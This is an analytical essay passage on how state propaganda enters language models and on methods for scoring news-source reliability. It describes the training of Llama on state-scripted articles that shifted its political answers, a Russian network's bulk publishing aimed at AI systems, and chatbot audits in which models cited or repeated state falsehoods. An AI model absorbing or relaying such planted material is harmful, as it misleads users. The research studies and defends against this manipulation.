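When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is "a democratic country". The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the training articles.

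This experiment shows that such text can shift a model's answers, but the shift would probably be smaller in a commercial system. Models tend to be influenced more by the text they were trained on last, which for Llama was the state articles. A commercial developer mixes such articles with trillions of other words and then trains the model further. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this, and got similar results when they repeated the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1.

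To look for the same effect in commercial models, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 identical political questions in Chinese and in English, expecting a model to draw more on Chinese training text when it answers in Chinese. They translated each pair of answers into a single language to hide the prompt language, then asked nine research assistants which answer was more favourable to China. The research assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8%, close to chance, for questions unrelated to China. With a language model as the judge, the figure for China questions ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English.

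Models also gave more favourable answers in Chinese to questions that ordinary people had asked. The team collected 822 prompts that ChatGPT users had written in Chinese about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The last study went beyond China to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in both the national language and English, and compared how favourable the answers were with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language were more favourable to the government than answers in English. Where it was freest, the two differed little, or the national-language answers were slightly more critical.

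This last result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom may have less independent writing online for reasons other than state control. The comparison between Chinese and English is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the language themselves, so it is clear that language caused the difference in the answers. But the comparison does not by itself show that state media is the reason, since people who write in Chinese might view China more favorably than people who write in English even without state influence. Waight and colleagues concede that each study has other possible explanations, and they base their argument on how consistent the six studies are with one another. I find the mechanism convincing for China, where there is some evidence for every step, but only plausible for most of the other 37 countries.

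The paper's main tests date from 2023 to early 2025, and models have changed a great deal since then. Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation test and the language comparisons on newer models and reported the results on a companion website. The newer models completed state-written phrases much more often than the older ones, and all of them still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and the pro-government tilt was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The rerun is evidence that the findings do not apply only to obsolete models, but it adds less about cause because it did not repeat the training experiment.

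Other governments' material reaches models the same way. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that an audit found pages from the Pravda network, the pro-Russian collection of republishing sites, in Common Crawl, along with signs that language models had absorbed them. The material may also reach models through Wikipedia, which most developers train on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes how Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as references, which makes the material look more respectable. Neither finding measures how much the material changed any model's answers.

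### Web retrieval: counting citations

When a chatbot searches the web, the publisher's name is still attached to the page, so auditors can count how often state outlets turn up. Between October and November 2025, FDD did this with its own list of state-aligned media. It asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tensions between China and Taiwan. A third of the questions were neutral, such as "What is the 'One China' policy?", and the rest favoured one side or the other. Each prompt ended with an instruction to cite sources, and the researchers opened a new chat for every question.

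State-aligned media appeared in 57% of the answers, but that figure depends heavily on counting Al Jazeera, whose classification is disputed. Al Jazeera appeared "52 percent of the time". If FDD calculated both percentages in the same way, only about 5% of the answers cited a listed outlet but not Al Jazeera. Many answers that cited Al Jazeera probably cited other listed outlets too, so an auditor who treated it as an ordinary news organisation would have found a rate above 5%, but possibly far below 57%.

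FDD's counting method may also matter. Al Jazeera received 228 citations. If all three models answered every question, they gave about 540 answers, so at most 42% of answers could have cited Al Jazeera. The 52% figure therefore probably counts a question whenever any of the three models cited Al Jazeera. If the 57% figure is counted the same way, the rate per answer is lower.

Any measure that counts answers with at least one listed source also rises with the number of citations per answer. If each citation has a 10% chance of pointing to a listed source, an answer with three citations has a 27% chance of including one, and an answer with ten has a 65% chance, even though the mix of sources is the same. Telling a chatbot to cite its sources may well increase the number of citations, and so raise the measure.

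The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also counted citations, but with a much narrower list of sources. For *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), its researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. They counted only sources attributable to the Russian state, including official channels, state-controlled media and covert sites that other evidence links to the state. These appeared in 18% of 300 answers. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for questions that assumed a pro-Russian view, and 24% for questions in which the user claimed to be a journalist and demanded material supporting such a view. Each type of question produced 100 answers, so the difference between the lowest and highest rates is about 13 answers.

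The two audits' results are closer when the comparison is limited to similar outlets and topics. In FDD's test, Pravda and TASS appeared for 20% of the neutral questions about Ukraine, not far from the Institute's 11%. Most of the gap between 57% and 18% comes from the choice of countries and outlets and from the inclusion of Gaza, which Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency cover heavily.

Lists of outlets also miss state media articles reposted on other sites. The Institute found ChatGPT citing an article by Russia's RT that an obscure Azerbaijani site had reposted. ChatGPT cited it in answer to prompts in three languages, none of which was the language of the article. Grok cited posts by pro-Russian influencers who often spread RT's material, but the Institute did not count these as state sources. Citations can also leave out pages that a chatbot used. During FDD's study, Claude began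 to credit some answers to "general knowledge" or "training data" instead of naming a page.

FDD lists further limits of its study. OpenAI updated ChatGPT while it was under way, the news changed (a ceasefire began in Gaza on 10 October), and all the questions were in English. The Institute asked each question only once per chatbot and language, so we can't tell whether differences between chatbots are real or due to chance. Neither audit was designed to measure whether the answers were true.

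A citation can do harm even when the answer is sound. FDD points out that a user who follows the link may land on a page more extreme than the answer. In one case, ChatGPT said that Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza and linked to two listed sources whose headlines gave 70% and 81%. The figures may not measure quite the same thing, but a reader trying to check the answer would be confused. Access to state media through chatbots also raises a legal question in Europe. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that an investigation by Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots gave users access to material from Russian outlets under EU sanctions.

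### Scoring the truth of answers

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) checked whether chatbots repeated specific falsehoods as fact. NPR worked with NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news sites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The two organisations wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the falsehood was true. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

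NPR's journalists compared the answers with NewsGuard's fact-checks. An answer counted as a debunk only if it opened by correcting the falsehood, accurately analysed the claim or its sourcing in the body, and reached the right conclusion. If it did only some of these things, NPR called it muddled and counted it as a kind of failure. Under this demanding standard, Meta AI got no credit for doubts it raised only in the sixth paragraph of its answer about a report wrongly attributed to the French magazine *Le Point*.

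On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked the chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot corrected the false premise.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, counting a search as a failure if all the relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. By that measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that search engines place above their results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. NPR identified state outlets among the links using several databases, including the State Media Monitor's, and found that AI answers and search engines mostly linked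 to such outlets at similar rates.

Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use, and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. Few people do ask about any particular propaganda story, so the three-quarters figure is a poor measure of the average user's risk. The sample was also small and in English. NewsGuard had a commercial interest in the subject, but the result did not obviously serve that interest, since the chatbots did better than many researchers had feared.

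The FDD and NPR findings are compatible because citations of state media and errors are only loosely connected. When NPR's researchers asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, it answered that the numbers seemed to come "from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts" and not from audited data. An answer like that may well link to state media, which would count against the chatbot in FDD's tally, but it would be a correct response in NPR's.

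In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked falsehoods to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025. They used four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. For each answer, they recorded whether it supported the falsehood and whether it cited the Pravda network. Their totals give this breakdown, assuming that the four answers they describe as using Pravda links to support a falsehood are among the 21 that supported one.

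| | Supported the falsehood | Did not support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited Pravda | 4 | 30 | 34 |
| Did not cite Pravda | 17 | 365 | 382 |
| Total | 21 | 395 | 416 |

An auditor who counted citations to Pravda would have flagged 34 answers, only four of which supported the falsehood, and missed 17 others that supported it. Citing Pravda is still a warning sign, since 12% of the answers that did so supported the falsehood, compared with about 4% of the others, although four cases are too few to say much. NPR found a similar pattern with Claude, which cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in answers that debunked it. The sources may have misled Claude, or there may have been fewer good pages about those stories.

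Two-thirds of the 30 harmless answers warned that the claims were unverified or linked them to disinformation. The other third presented Pravda as one side in a set of conflicting reports. These answers did not endorse the claims, but they failed to weigh the source's reliability.

### LLM grooming or data voids

The reason chatbots repeat state falsehoods is disputed. One explanation is LLM grooming, which means publishing material in bulk so that language models will absorb or cite it. DFRLab credits the phrase to the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation. NewsGuard popularized the idea in March 2025, when Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* that ten leading AI tools repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33% of the time.

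The evidence of grooming comes as much from the network's behaviour as from the chatbots'. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes about 150 sites that publish tens of thousands of articles a week and seem to be aimed at search engines and AI models rather than human readers. It also quotes John Mark Dougan, a pro-Kremlin propagandist, who told a meeting in Moscow in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark is stronger evidence of intent than of success, because propagandists have reason to exaggerate their influence to the people who pay them.

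The rival explanation is the data void, a subject on which a search returns few or no trustworthy pages. If a user asks about something that no reliable outlet has covered, the chatbot finds only unreliable ones. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if grooming had worked on a large scale, Pravda links would appear in answers to all kinds of prompts. They tested five prompts from NewsGuard's report, five that closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites (including some about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia), and three about well-known falsehoods that major outlets had debunked. Of the 34 Pravda citations, 20 appeared in answers to the prompts based on obscure stories, 14 in answers to NewsGuard's prompts, and none in answers to the prompts about well-known falsehoods.

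Alyukov and colleagues also criticised NewsGuard's method. They said its report lacked a full set of prompts and a coding scheme, used obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and mixed up answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The last point could explain much of the gap between NewsGuard's 33% and their own 5%, but the tests also differed in other ways. NewsGuard tested ten tools, including Mistral's, Meta's and You.com's, while Alyukov and colleagues tested four. They also ran their test about a month after NewsGuard's report had drawn attention to the problem, when some companies may already have acted. Sadeghi writes that by NewsGuard's audit in May, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites.

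The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit found only two links to the Pravda network in all its results, which supports Alyukov and colleagues on one point. But Maristany de las Casas says researchers have too little access to companies' data to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

Data voids and grooming overlap more than the argument between supporters of the two explanations suggests. In January 2025, Russian state media claimed that a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih had killed a Danish F-16 pilot called Jepp Hansen. Denmark's military said that it had no such instructor. Because the story was invented, the only pages that matched the name and the event were the ones that spread it, and several chatbots repeated it. An invented event creates a data void, and the inventor is the first to fill it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create voids deliberately,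 and Sadeghi describes voids and grooming together. Her colleague Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, does the same in *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation* and complains that misinformation sites are often the only news that models can reach.

The remaining dispute is mostly about the remedy. Alyukov and colleagues want search engines to warn about data voids and news organisations to fill them. NewsGuard sells FAILSafe, which gives AI companies fact-checks of current falsehoods and a list of the sites that spread them, so it earns money if companies see the threat as hostile manipulation that needs constant monitoring. That is a reason to want the full prompts and coding rules behind its audits, though it doesn't make the audits wrong.

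The Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for disinformation risk, deliberately chose data voids for its test in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites and had little or no mainstream coverage. Each model gave 128 answers to questions on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

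The models differed in how often they endorsed the claims they repeated. When Mistral repeated a claim, it stated it as fact 48% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of such answers, and Mistral in 20%. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Defence Ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral gave four different kinds of answer in eight attempts, from an unqualified yes to a statement that there was no evidence for the claim, so an auditor who asked only once could have reported any of them.

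GDI's 70% and NPR's three-quarters are also compatible. NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 of NPR's stories, and most were probably prominent enough for other outlets to have covered. GDI picked claims that such outlets had ignored. Work by Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher quoted by NPR, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers also found that fact-checks in the training data can greatly improve models' answers.

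GDI then gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. The sites appeared in 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and in only one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. The test was too small to rule out a modest effect, but Sadeghi reports a similar result from NewsGuard's May audit, in which chatbots that no longer cited Pravda repeated the same stories from other unreliable sites. Blocking a site does little if the claim has already spread and no reliable source has rebutted it.

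In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a study of the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which both the EU and the United States have sanctioned. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, set up the foundation in 2021 to look like a human rights charity. According to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), Demos took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, wrote prompts about them in English, French and German, and gave these to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral. One of the claims was that Ukraine was processing dead soldiers into meat products.

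In 52% of the answers, the models rejected or debunked the claim in some way. In 16.6% they treated the foundation's material as a legitimate part of a debate or endorsed it. In 30.9% they discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions. Demos's researchers say that the Russians surrounded the documents with many small technical details that make the foundation look genuine to an AI system and its pages easier to find. flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about one time in six but denies that this shows deliberate rigging. The objection seems right about the percentages, because a topic with little other coverage would produce similar ones without manipulation. Only the technical evidence about the pages could show whether someone designed them for AI systems.

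OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a since-retired model that had been available only through its API, which developers use to build on a model, and not in ChatGPT. Mistral also distinguished the raw model in the study from its finished product. Their objection has some force, but users don't necessarily see better answers. When FDD repeated part of its study through APIs, it found fewer state-aligned sources than in the chat interfaces. Al Jazeera appeared for 45% of the Gaza questions through APIs, compared with 70% in the chat interfaces, and Anadolu Agency appeared twice rather than 14 times on the neutral ones. An audit through an API can therefore understate how often the public sees state-aligned sources cited.

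### Pages that chatbots cannot open

Some data voids affect only AI systems. A reader with a subscription may find a dozen careful articles on a subject, while a chatbot finds none because the publishers charge for access or block automated visitors. FDD cites a study by BuzzStream, a digital public relations firm, which found that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their pages to answer questions, as well as from collecting them for training. Publishers have good reasons to do this. They may lose visits that would have brought in advertising or subscriptions when a chatbot summarises their articles, and several are suing AI companies for using their work without payment.

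State outlets rarely have that problem. A government that funds a broadcaster to spread its views benefits when people or AI systems read it for free. Al Jazeera has more than a million freely accessible articles in English, Arabic and other languages, and it does not block the main search bots. Waight and colleagues make the same point about training data. Free state news is easy to collect, while newspapers in democracies have lost income and put up paywalls. As publishers withdraw, state media's share of the remaining material grows, even if state outlets publish nothing new.

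This explanation is plausible, but none of the audits tested it directly. FDD uses it to explain its findings without comparing subjects on which independent outlets are open with subjects on which they are closed. Two results suggest that it is only a partial explanation. NPR found that chatbots linked to state media at about the same rate as search engines, which most publishers allow on their sites because they want the traffic. If blocking were the main cause, the chatbots should have linked to state media clearly more often. The same publishers' restrictions also presumably applied to FDD's API test, where the models cited far fewer state outlets, so the way a company builds its search tool must matter as well. A good test would put the same questions to a chatbot before and after a large publisher gives it access.

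FDD's own comparisons with Google don't settle whether chatbots do worse than search. FDD reports that Claude cited Pravda for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, while a Google search for the same question had no Pravda page in its first 100 results. It found the same for three questions on which ChatGPT had cited Al Mayadeen, an outlet aligned with Hezbollah. But FDD chose these examples because the chatbots had done badly on them, so Google was almost bound to look better.

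Wikipedia partly makes up for the missing pages. It is free to read, and its editors can summarise paywalled reporting, so a chatbot may get information from articles it cannot read directly. Wikipedia was the most cited source in FDD's study, appearing for 80% of the questions. FDD regards this dependence as a danger because organised groups of editors can slant articles on contested subjects. The Pravda links that DFRLab describes show that state material can also reach chatbots through Wikipedia.

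How much a label can achieve depends on which sources a chatbot can access. If the only newspaper to report the inspectors' warnings about the collapsed dam blocked the chatbot's search tool, the chatbot would find the state broadcaster's story about a timely evacuation. A label would correctly lead it to treat that story as weak evidence, but it would still have no information about the inspectors' warnings.

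## Track records: estimating reliability from past accuracy

An outlet's track record is evidence of how it has behaved, whereas an ownership label only lets us guess how it will behave. Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best guide when judging between rival experts. Calculating a score from a record is simple, but getting a fair set of checked claims is much harder, because few claims from most outlets have been checked and fact-checkers tend to pick claims that look false.

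### From checked claims to a score

Auditors would list the factual claims, but not the opinions, that an outlet published over a period such as a year. They would draw some at random and check each against independent evidence. The simplest score is the share that are accurate, so 18 accurate claims out of 20 would give 0.90. This share is a poor estimate when few claims have been checked, because an outlet with only one checked claim can score only 0 or 1.

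The usual correction adds some imaginary claims to the count. If k of n checked claims were accurate, then

estimated accuracy = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

Here a and b are the numbers of imaginary accurate and inaccurate claims that represent what the auditors assumed before they checked anything. With a = b = 2, an outlet with no checked claims scores 2/4, or 0.50. One accurate claim out of one raises the score to 0.60, and 18 out of 20 give 20/24, or 0.83. At 180 out of 200 the score is 0.89, close to the raw accuracy of 0.90, because the four imaginary claims have little effect among so many real ones.

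A score also needs a margin of error. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which describes a shared memory for teams of AI agents, uses Wilson intervals, a type of confidence interval that works well with small samples. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.70 to 0.97 for an outlet that was accurate in 18 of 20 checks, and from 0.85 to 0.93 for one that was accurate in 180 of 200. Twenty checks can therefore distinguish a good outlet from a terrible one, but not from a mediocre one.

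An ownership label can enter the formula through a and b. Suppose auditors found that outlets under full government control were right about one time in five (an invented figure) on matters that affect the government's reputation. They could then start every such outlet at a = 4 and b = 16, which gives a score of 0.20 and gives the label the same weight as 20 checked claims. The table compares this with no label and with a label given the weight of 200 claims.

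| Starting assumption | No checks | 18 of 20 accurate | 180 of 200 accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label (a = 2, b = 2) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Label worth 20 claims (a = 4, b = 16) | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Label worth 200 claims (a = 40, b = 160) | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.55 |

In the middle row, the label matters a great deal at first and very little after 200 checks. In the bottom row, an outlet that was right nine times out of ten still scores barely above 50%. The choice of a + b therefore matters as much as the starting score, and it should depend on how much outlets with the same label differ in accuracy. If some state broadcasters are careful and others invent stories freely, the label is weak evidence about any one of them and should count for no more than a few checked claims. Someone would have to measure that variation, since the State Media Monitor's categories record who controls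 an outlet, not how often it is right.

A chatbot also needs to convert the score into a likelihood ratio. The score is the share of an outlet's published claims that are true, so an outlet can score highly by printing things that nearly everyone gets right. The average likelihood ratio is the odds implied by the score, divided by the odds that a claim of that kind is true before anyone reports it. A score of 0.83 means odds of about 5 to 1. If half of such claims are true to begin with, the ratio is about 5. If 80% are true, the prior odds are already 4 to 1 and the ratio is only about 1.25.

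### Which claims get checked

Real track records rarely come from random samples. Fact-checking organisations pick claims that seem important, popular or harmful. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) report that staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, favour claims that many people share, that could hurt someone or that Facebook users have flagged. The staff often drop investigations that are inconclusive or find nothing wrong, so the published checks lean towards falsehoods. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues therefore warn against generalising from a set of fact-checks.

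Fact-checkers' choice of which claims to examine can greatly distort an outlet's measured accuracy. If an outlet makes 1,000 claims in a year, 50 of them false, and fact-checkers examine 40% of the false claims and 2% of the true ones, about 51% of the claims they examine will be false, compared with 5% of all the outlet's claims.

| | False | True | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 50 | 950 | 95% |
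| Checked | 20 | 19 | 49% |

The way auditors choose which claims to check can make an outlet that is right 19 times out of 20 appear to be right 49% of the time. Adding imaginary claims to the record doesn't fix this, because it corrects for small samples. Checking ten times as many claims, chosen the same way, would only make the auditors more confident in the 49% figure.

Fact-checkers probably don't choose claims the same way for every outlet. If they did, the scores would be too low but would still rank the outlets correctly. Suppose a second outlet is right only 90% of the time, but its mistakes seldom go viral, so fact-checkers examine 10% of its false claims and 2% of its true ones. Of 1,000 claims, they check 10 false and 18 true, so the outlet's record shows 64% accuracy, which is better than the first outlet's even though the second makes errors twice as often.

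Fact-checkers' verdicts on individual claims seem sound. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* took a random sample of 100 statements that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had examined. Snopes had checked only 8 of them and FactCheck.org only 21, but neither site disagreed with PolitiFact about whether a statement was true. One can therefore trust a fact-check of a claim without trusting an outlet's score based on counting fact-checks.

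Most outlets have few fact-checks to count. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) covers 2,672 websites, nearly all with known credibility problems. Only 67 of them (2.5%) had any entries in Google's database of fact-checks, and the conspiracy site Infowars had eight. One part of the CRED-1 score falls as a site's number of fact-checks rises, regardless of how much the site publishes. A site that publishes a lot will therefore tend to lose more points than one that publishes little and is wrong just as often.

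Auditors can deal with this selection in two ways. If they know the rates at which fact-checkers pick true and false claims, they can divide each count by its rate. In the example, 20 / 0.40 gives the 50 false claims and 19 / 0.02 gives the 950 true ones. But nobody outside a fact-checking organisation knows those rates, and people inside probably don't either, since they would need to know how many false claims they had missed. Auditors can instead check a random sample, which is laborious. If an outlet is 95% accurate, they need to check about 200 claims to estimate its accuracy to within about three percentage points, and most of the work goes into confirming things that nobody doubted.

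### Estimating sources and claims together

Computer scientists have tried to avoid most of that checking. Accurate sources mostly publish true claims, and true claims mostly come from accurate sources, so an algorithm can start with a rough guess about the sources, use it to judge the claims, use those judgements to improve the guess, and repeat. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) reviews the field that grew out of this idea. TruthFinder (Yin, Han and Yu, 2007) was an early method.

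Suppose three outlets answer four questions about the collapsed dam, and outlet A happens to be right every time.

| Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the dam | 60 m | 60 m | 60 m |
| Year of completion | 1974 | 1974 | 1979 |
| Inspections last year | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| People missing | 41 | 29 | 35 |

The algorithm starts by assuming that each outlet is right 80% of the time and that every question has ten possible wrong answers, so an outlet has a 2% chance of giving any particular wrong answer. If the dam dates from 1974, the chance of seeing these three answers is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.02, or 0.0128. If it dates from 1979, the chance is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.8, or 0.00032. After a small allowance for years that no outlet mentioned, the probability is 97% for 1974 and 2% for 1979. The same calculation gives a probability of 97% for three inspections, near certainty for the height, and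 31% for each of the three figures for the missing.

An outlet's new accuracy is the average probability of its answers. A's is (1.00 + 0.97 + 0.97 + 0.31) / 4, or 0.81, and B and C each get 0.58. The second pass uses these figures in place of 0.8, which breaks the tie. The probability of A's count, 41 missing, rises to 55%, and the probabilities of the other two counts fall to 17% each. A's accuracy rises to 0.87. The algorithm repeats these steps until the numbers settle, and it identifies A as the most accurate outlet without anyone checking a fact.

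Suppose C closes its newsroom and copies all of B's answers. B and C now both report five inspections and 29 missing, and A disagrees with them on both questions. After one pass, the algorithm estimates A's accuracy at 0.51 and B's and C's at 0.99. After two, it assigns a probability of almost 1 to the claim that 29 people are missing. A got everything right but ends up with the lowest score, and C's copying has made B's errors look confirmed.

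*Integrating Conflicting Data*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, gives an example with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. One source is right about all five people, but two others copy from a third that makes mistakes, and a majority vote picks the wrong employer for three of the five. Estimating accuracy without allowing for the copying gives even worse results, because the copied source and one of its copiers appear to be the most accurate. Copying also spreads false news, and *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, cites the premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. An algorithm has to discount copies before counting votes, and shared errors are the best clue to who copied whom.

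The largest published test of the method is Google's *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), which used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion simple facts, such as a person's nationality, from more than two billion web pages. The programs introduced far more errors than the pages contained, so the researchers estimated separately whether a page contained a fact and whether the fact was true. This kept a program's misreadings from lowering a website's score. About three-quarters of the pages yielded fewer than five facts, but the method could pool them with other pages from the same website. The researchers were able to score about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

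The error in the method's stated probabilities fell by about nine-tenths when the researchers set each source's initial accuracy by comparing its facts with Freebase, a public database of facts that people had already established, instead of assuming 80% for every source. They also judged the results largely against Freebase, so the improvement may be partly circular. Still, it fits the conclusion of Merdes and colleagues that formal models have difficulty establishing trust in sources without prior information.

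The scores were almost unrelated to PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a page. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also examined 100 websites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy, of which only 20 had a high PageRank. Most of the other 15 were sites whose facts were too trivial to count. On one site about Hindi films, for example, most of the facts were that a film is in Hindi, so its high accuracy did not mean a high likelihood ratio. Dong and colleagues left the detection of copying between sources to future work, because nobody had managed to do it across billions of sources.

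### What has followed

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) adapts iterative weighted voting to chatbots that look things up. For each question, a language model writes a separate answer from each source's documents, or "I don't know" if they contain nothing relevant. The system takes a vote, scores each source by how often it agreed with the winning answers, then votes again with more weight on the better sources. When a user later asks a question, the system consults only the four most reliable sources with relevant documents.

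In a simulation with nine sources, some right 90% of the time and the rest only 10%, majority voting failed once more than four sources were bad, while the weighted system stayed accurate. Hwang and colleagues then tested the system on real sources. For one politician, PolitiFact had rated 64 of 388 statements true (16.5%), and the system estimated 17.5% by searching Google News. For an X account that posts breaking news, it estimated 66% against a true figure of 74%. The politician's result is impressive, but the task was easier than it looks, since the news search may have returned the fact-checks themselves. The result also covers only the statements that PolitiFact chose to check, and the politician may well be right more often overall.

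Other recent work casts some doubt on whether scoring sources is worthwhile. Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026), in *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, gave language models conflicting records about books, films and flights and asked for the correct values. The models beat the classic algorithms on all three datasets without scoring the sources. However, a model's training data may include who wrote a book or directed a film, but it won't include recent facts such as how many people went missing last week. *ConflictScore* (2026), a method for measuring how language models handle contradictory documents, treats all documents as equally reliable. When its developers had a model rate the documents for trustworthiness first, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%. Scores probably help most when sources differ widely in reliability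 and contradict one another, as in Hwang's simulation, and do little when most of the retrieved pages are sound.

Speed is another obstacle. The loop has to run over the whole collection of sources and claims, but a shared memory for AI agents must accept or reject each new entry at once, as *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* points out. A chatbot also has to answer questions quickly. Developers can run the loop overnight and let the chatbot look up the results, as in Hwang's system, but the scores will then lag behind events.

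### How far expert ratings agree

Professional ratings of news outlets offer a shortcut, if they are accurate. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. The smallest, by professional fact-checkers, covers 60 outlets, and the largest, NewsGuard's, covers 8,178.

The correlations between pairs of sets of ratings ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Lin and colleagues estimated the missing ratings statistically and merged the sets into one rating for each of 11,520 websites. They left out NewsGuard's scores because its licence forbids publishing them in that form.

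Two sets of ratings can rank outlets in a similar order, and so correlate highly, while giving them very different scores. On a common scale from 0 to 1, 80% of the fact-checkers' outlets fall below 0.60, compared with only 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes Media, a company that rates outlets for reliability and bias. A researcher who treats everything below 0.60 as misinformation will get very different totals from the two sets. Raters also agree less about outlets in the middle of the scale than about those at the ends. All of them put the health site Natural News near the bottom, but Common Dreams, a progressive site, gets 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. Breitbart, on the right, gets about 0.50 from three raters, 0.18 from the fact-checkers and 0 from another list.

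The agreement among the six sets of ratings is good evidence that a rating doesn't just reflect one organisation's quirks, since the raters use different criteria and still produce similar rankings. It is weaker evidence than six independent opinions would be, because one of the sets, the Iffy index, consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had already rated low, according to Loth and colleagues. By Goldman's rule for dependent sources, its agreement with Media Bias/Fact Check adds almost no evidence. Lin and colleagues also accept that any bias shared by all the raters will remain in the merged rating. For example, if every rater gives credit for a published corrections policy, a careful village paper without one will lose points with all of them.

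The ratings also don't measure accuracy in the sense of the formula above. NewsGuard, whose scores critics dispute, awards points on nine criteria, four of which concern transparency, according to Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets*. A score of 80 doesn't mean that 80% of an outlet's claims are true, so nobody can use it directly in Bayes' theorem. Someone would first have to check random claims from outlets at each score level to estimate what share are true.

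Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025), in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, found that a yes-or-no division into trustworthy and untrustworthy outlets is sensitive to changes in NewsGuard's database over time, and they recommend using the full score instead. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), three language models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites rated unreliable by NewsGuard, although their disagreements followed the outlets' political leanings.

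### Outlets without a record

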